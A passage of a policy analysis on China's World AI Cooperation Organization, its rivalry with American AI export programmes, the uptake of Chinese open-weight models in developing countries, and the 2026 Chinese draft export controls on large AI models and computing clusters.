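There is less overlap on rules. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in July 2026, but Magliveras sees no prospect that it will lead to binding law. He suggests that WAICO might itself produce binding principles, which the UN would then find hard to ignore. Governments outside WAICO would have had no part in writing them. However, Magliveras cites no article that empowers the Council to bind its members, and a body that relies on consensus among Brazil, Iran, Russia and Kenya may struggle to agree on strict rules.

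Some analysts see WAICO mainly as a rival to Western-led bodies. In the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China called it "a deliberate counterweight" to groups such as the Global Partnership on AI. That partnership promotes AI principles drawn up by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Governments can belong to both organisations, as Brazil, Senegal and Serbia do.

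### Chinese standards and the question of traction

The concern about standards arises because one of WAICO's functions is to align governance rules and technical specifications. A common standard can spare a small country the cost of writing its own rules. But if the standard follows Chinese practice, Chinese companies will already comply, while their competitors will have to adapt. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's main functions. Six RCC members were among the original signatories.

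SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards. China's best defence is the voting rule, under which other members could reject a Chinese draft. But many members are joining because they have too few engineers who could judge such a draft.

Schaefer expects WAICO to give developing countries "a pathway" to Chinese AI. She thinks the offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations, which have not been very successful. Her reasons are that American frontier models are expensive and that many governments dislike following rules that others wrote. But she doubts that WAICO is gaining substantial support and wants to see a broader range of countries sign first.

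The later signatures only partly meet her test. Vietnam and Tanzania are sizeable countries, and Georgia has applied to join the European Union. But the eight newcomers also include Iran and Sudan, and none is a leading AI power or a major aid donor. A signature from India, a Gulf state or an EU member would be stronger evidence that WAICO appeals to countries not already inclined to work with China.

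### The American response

President Donald Trump's administration opposes giving international organisations control over AI, whether the UN or China takes the lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to impose centralised control and global governance. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, accused such bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and called for countering Chinese influence in them.

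Despite this opposition, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*).

The United States also has an offer for foreign governments. On 23 July 2025, three days before Li proposed WAICO, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Under the order, groups of companies assemble "full-stack" packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications. The government selects some of these packages for diplomatic support and access to federal finance such as loans and guarantees. The companies must still comply with American export controls.

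These packages are for sale, so the programme, like WAICO, does not promise technology transfer. It does directly cover computing hardware, a subject on which Chinese officials have been vague. A country that can borrow the money may find the American offer easier to evaluate, while one that cannot may get more from a free training place and an open-weight Chinese model. Many governments will presumably try to use both.

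George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Pax Silica's signatories include Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India, none of which was on WAICO's August list. The comparison fits the two initiatives' diplomacy better than their content, because Pax Silica aims to secure supplies among partners, whereas WAICO's first priority is capacity building. The export programme competes with WAICO more directly.

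### WAICO since July 2026

The main legal step since the summer has been China's ratification of the treaty. The standing committee of its legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily presented the vote, which came less than four months after the signing, as proof of China's commitment.

China was the first signatory to ratify the agreement, which then needed two more ratifications to enter into force. This should not be difficult with 38 signatories, but until it happens WAICO has no Council that can formally elect a chair, set contributions or approve a budget. SESEC, writing after the August list was complete, described the leadership and governance as unsettled. On 9 November Guo said China would work to get the organisation running and focus it on practical cooperation and capacity building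 for the Global South. He did not name a head, a budget or a date for the first Council meeting.

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has already offered to host a regional office for Central Asia, according to Caixin Global's summary.

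## What China has delivered and what it restricts

Developing countries get most of the Chinese AI they use from companies, as free downloads or paid services. The Chinese government's own aid has mainly been short courses and a weather-warning system. Computing power is mostly for sale, though Chinese state loans have paid for some data centres. In October 2026 China began requiring companies to register certain AI technologies before transferring them abroad, and published a draft list of longer-term controls.

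### Training and applications

China promised ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. By May 2026, Fu had counted only three, with nearly 200 participants. If those three include the first Shanghai workshop, one took place before Wang Yi announced the plan.

China may still have met its target, because its ministries run many seminars for foreign officials outside the Group of Friends, and some of those seminars may have covered AI. The three workshops are therefore a minimum count. The participant figures come from Chinese officials and state media, and they measure attendance, which is weak evidence of what the officials could do when they got home.

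MAZU is the best-documented application. The China Meteorological Administration launched it in Shanghai in July 2025 and presented it to Djibouti and Mongolia. The administration had already supplied Pakistan, Ethiopia and Solomon Islands with cloud-based warning systems, and it said at the launch that about 35 countries in Asia and Africa were trying out the urban version. A year later Xi promised to enable 30 countries to use MAZU, which may largely mean turning trials into regular service. A better test than the number of countries would be whether their forecasters issue earlier or more accurate warnings than before.

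### Use of open-weight models

Chinese AI models that are free to download have spread much further than Chinese aid. Sunbird AI, a non-profit organisation in Uganda, built its Sunflower models on Alibaba's Qwen 3 and trained them to handle 31 Ugandan languages. Sunbird's engineers had the skills and language data to adapt Qwen 3, and because Alibaba had published the weights, they needed no approval or funding from a Chinese ministry.

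It is harder to say how common such projects are, because each measure of use counts something different. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American models. But automated systems often download the same file many times, and a single download can serve one student or a million customers. The totals also do not show how many downloads went to developing countries.

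Derivative models, which developers make by retraining an existing model, are better evidence that someone has done real work. In September 2025, 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). This measure leaves out everyone who uses a model unchanged or keeps the adapted version private, and it counts an abandoned experiment the same as a model used by a national health service.

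A third measure is traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that software developers use to query many competing models. Chinese companies made the four most-used models there in one week of June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), which also described Chinese open models as popular in many developing countries. But OpenRouter's customers are not typical of those countries. *State of AI* (2025), a report by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, traced less than half a percent of the platform's traffic to Africa, based on billing location. OpenRouter's data also exclude models that people run on their own machines.

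Microsoft's AI Economy Institute (2026) estimated in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, had 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and that its use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, based these estimates on data from its own products. The estimates mainly reflect chatbot use, not people running the model themselves. DeepSeek's highest shares are in countries where American companies offer little or no service, so lack of choice explains part of its success.

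These figures show that Chinese models are widely used and that developers adapt them, but they do not give a reliable estimate of the models' share in the Global South. They also measure the success of companies, which release models to attract developers and sell them cloud services. The Chinese government has contributed mainly by allowing the releases.

### Data centres and chips

Chinese computing infrastructure abroad is partly aid and partly business. In 2019 Kenya agreed that Huawei would build a data centre and related smart-city systems at Konza, a new town near Nairobi, for 17.5 billion shillings (then about $170 million), with concessional Chinese finance. Senegal opened a national data centre in 2021 with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment, and its president ordered government data moved there from servers abroad. Both countries must repay the loans. The centres also predate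 the generative AI boom, and a data centre with only ordinary servers cannot train a large model.

The cloud regions are commercial, and having one nearby gives customers no right to a discount. A cloud region is a group of data centres from which a company rents out computing by the hour. Alibaba has regions in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Mexico, and Huawei has them in South Africa, Egypt, Brazil and several other countries. A local region shortens delays and can help a customer comply with laws on where data must stay.

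AI chips are the scarcest item. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend AI hardware, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. That July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered small numbers of older Ascend chips to customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not completed a deal.

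American export controls limit what China can offer. They restrict the sale to China of advanced chips and of the equipment and components that Chinese factories need to make such chips. The US Commerce Department also warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could breach American export rules, which might deter a government that also buys from American companies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls have helped keep American developers ahead, although Chinese rivals are finding workarounds.

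Chinese companies want the same chips. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Setting aside 5% for developing countries would have provided at most 10,000 chips, enough for one large cluster. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Output is growing, but every chip China sends abroad as aid is still one that a Chinese developer would have bought. This is probably much of the reason China's promises are vague about compute.

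### The talks before the export rules

China began to consider limits on its own models while it was promising to share them. The commerce ministry led closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.AI) in June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Reuters reported the talks in July, the same month Xi told the Shanghai conference to encourage open source.

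The two positions are less contradictory than they look. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also called in the same speech for AI to remain secure and controllable, and that Chinese regulations routinely give development and security equal emphasis. In August, Webster thought the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

A dispute over the start-up Manus gave the government another reason to act. Manus, which makes an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself), developed its technology in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta then agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion, but Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026 and Manus abandoned it in August. 荣 (2026) writes in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for a Chinese magazine, that the case played an important part in shaping the new controls.

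### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48. It proposed additions to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted, and imposed a temporary duty to register exports of those technologies. The duty took effect immediately, while the proposed additions were open for comment until 15 November.

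The draft covers 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. A ban means that nobody may export the technology, while a restriction means that the exporter needs a licence. As 荣 sets out the draft, the core technology of a large model would fall under restriction if the model met any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
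- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 290 days to reach the first figure, a one followed by 26 zeros. The third test depends on how a model ranks against its competitors, so a fairly small model could meet it by being unusually good, and could later drop out of the top ten without changing. 荣 does not say which ranking the ministries would use.

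The draft would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Controls on computing clusters would start at 10,000 accelerator cards, the boards that carry AI chips. 荣 expects that a Chinese company would need a licence to export the complete hardware and software plan for a centre of that size to the Middle East or South-East Asia. The draft would also restrict exports of designs for many advanced chips, including those made at 14 nanometres or below, but not sales of the finished chips, so developing countries could still buy any that were available.

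The controls have large exceptions. They do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. For new open-source releases, the commerce ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licences, issued more or less as soon as a company files. The same would apply to computing centres that Chinese companies build and run for themselves abroad. API access, apps, websites and small models that run on a user's own device would not count as exports of large-model technology.

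The spokesperson also promised "more convenience and support" (translated) for technology exports that WAICO members need for capacity building. This is one of the few concrete advantages China has attached to membership, but the spokesperson did not say which licences would become easier to get or how much easier.

The registration duty covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and cases in which a foreign entity gains control of the technology's owner. It also applies to exports already under way, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies must report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price.

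On paper, registration only requires companies to supply information. But on 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". If companies obtain these rights by registering, officials may be able to withhold them, which would make registration work much like a licensing requirement.

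The duty continued after the comment deadline and lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect. The announcement gives no date for that. Earlier practice suggests it will take some months, as the ministries proposed controls on battery technology in January 2025 and adopted them that July.

### A ministry that wants a Chinese model

Suppose the agriculture ministry with the cassava service wants to use a Chinese model. Its position would depend on how it obtains the model and whether the developer has already published the weights. The table shows how the draft would apply if the ministries adopted it unchanged.

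| Route | Chinese export rules | Hardware the ministry needs | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access to any model | Not covered | Phones, office computers and an internet connection | Its own app; the provider sets the price and can end the service |
| Download of a small published model | Not covered | A workstation with one good graphics card | Its copy, its data and any retraining |
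| Download of a published model above a threshold | Not covered | A server with about eight top-end AI chips, or several servers | The same, if it can afford the machines |
| Unpublished model above a threshold, on the ministry's servers | Licence required | The same, or more | Whatever the contract allows |
| Unpublished model above a threshold, on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence | As for API access | As for API access |

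The hardware needed to run a model depends on the size of its file. Each parameter takes up half a byte in a common compressed format, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, plus some working space, which a good laptop has. A model with 2 trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes. It would just fit on eight Nvidia H200s, powerful AI chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. The ministry would also need steady electricity, cooling and someone to repair the server.

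The small model might be good enough. If 10,000 farmers a day each received an answer of 500 tokens (word fragments), the system would have to produce about 58 tokens a second on average, and several times more at busy hours. One modern AI chip running a small model can handle that. The model would need to read photographs, and the ministry would need to test it on local cassava, but the system would not need a national data centre.

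Whether a model's weights are published therefore matters more to this ministry than whether the model meets the thresholds. By 荣's account, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the world's top ten, so it meets the third test. The ministry could still download it, because DeepSeek has published the weights under a permissive licence. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so installing it on the ministry's own servers would require a licence. Many governments could not afford to run either model, so this difference would not affect them.

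### Does Chinese help create dependence?

Critics of relying on Chinese AI argue that low prices and free models lead foreign organisations to build on it, and that China can then cut off their access or demand something in return. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke argued that the government is making clear that it can cut off access, though it is not doing so. She thought a cut-off might hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than China's own AI industry.

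The risk of dependence is most obvious with API access. China's new export rules exempt it, so developing countries can still use Chinese AI in the form that gives them the least control. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) says the Chinese government wants more oversight of transfers of the underlying technology and its deployment on servers overseas. A developing country worried about dependence would want that kind of transfer.

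Downloaded models are strong evidence against the critics' argument. Nobody can recall a model from a server in Kampala, so Sunbird can keep improving Sunflower whatever officials in Beijing decide. Engineers can also retrain a model to change its behaviour. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China.

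But the reply applies only to what a country already has. If Chinese developers stopped publishing new models, Sunbird would keep Qwen 3 while competitors moved to better models. It could switch to an open model from another country, but it would have to repeat some of its training and testing. Repeating that work would be an inconvenience for a skilled team, but a serious problem for a ministry whose only programmer had left. Countries also depend on suppliers for hardware, since even those that can copy Chinese weights freely must still buy chips.

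American suppliers bring similar risks. Fortune suggested in June 2026 that a US ban on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models might vindicate China's pursuit of technological self-sufficiency. Developing countries could conclude that depending on either power is risky. Chinese open models reduce dependence on American companies, but a government that adopts them without training its own engineers may be exchanging one supplier for another.

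China denies that it is seeking leverage. The commerce ministry's spokesperson called the revision a routine part of managing trade in technology, not aimed at any particular country, region or entity, and said that most AI technology could still be exported freely. This explanation has some merit, because the ministries have revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001, the announcement names no target, and it is reasonable to control malicious software that can rewrite itself.

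It is still generous to call China's changes to its export rules routine. In August 2020 the ministries added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue while the United States was trying to force the sale of TikTok, which gave China a say in any deal. The 2026 draft came two months after the Manus affair. The promise of easier exports for WAICO members also means that the rules would favour some countries, though they single none out for punishment. India and Nigeria, which had not signed by August, could not count on that treatment.

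China's rules do not restrict published models, which makes them milder in one important respect than the American chip controls that China complains about. A government that wants to protect itself can therefore download the models it relies on now, store copies domestically and check that at least one non-Chinese model can do the same work.
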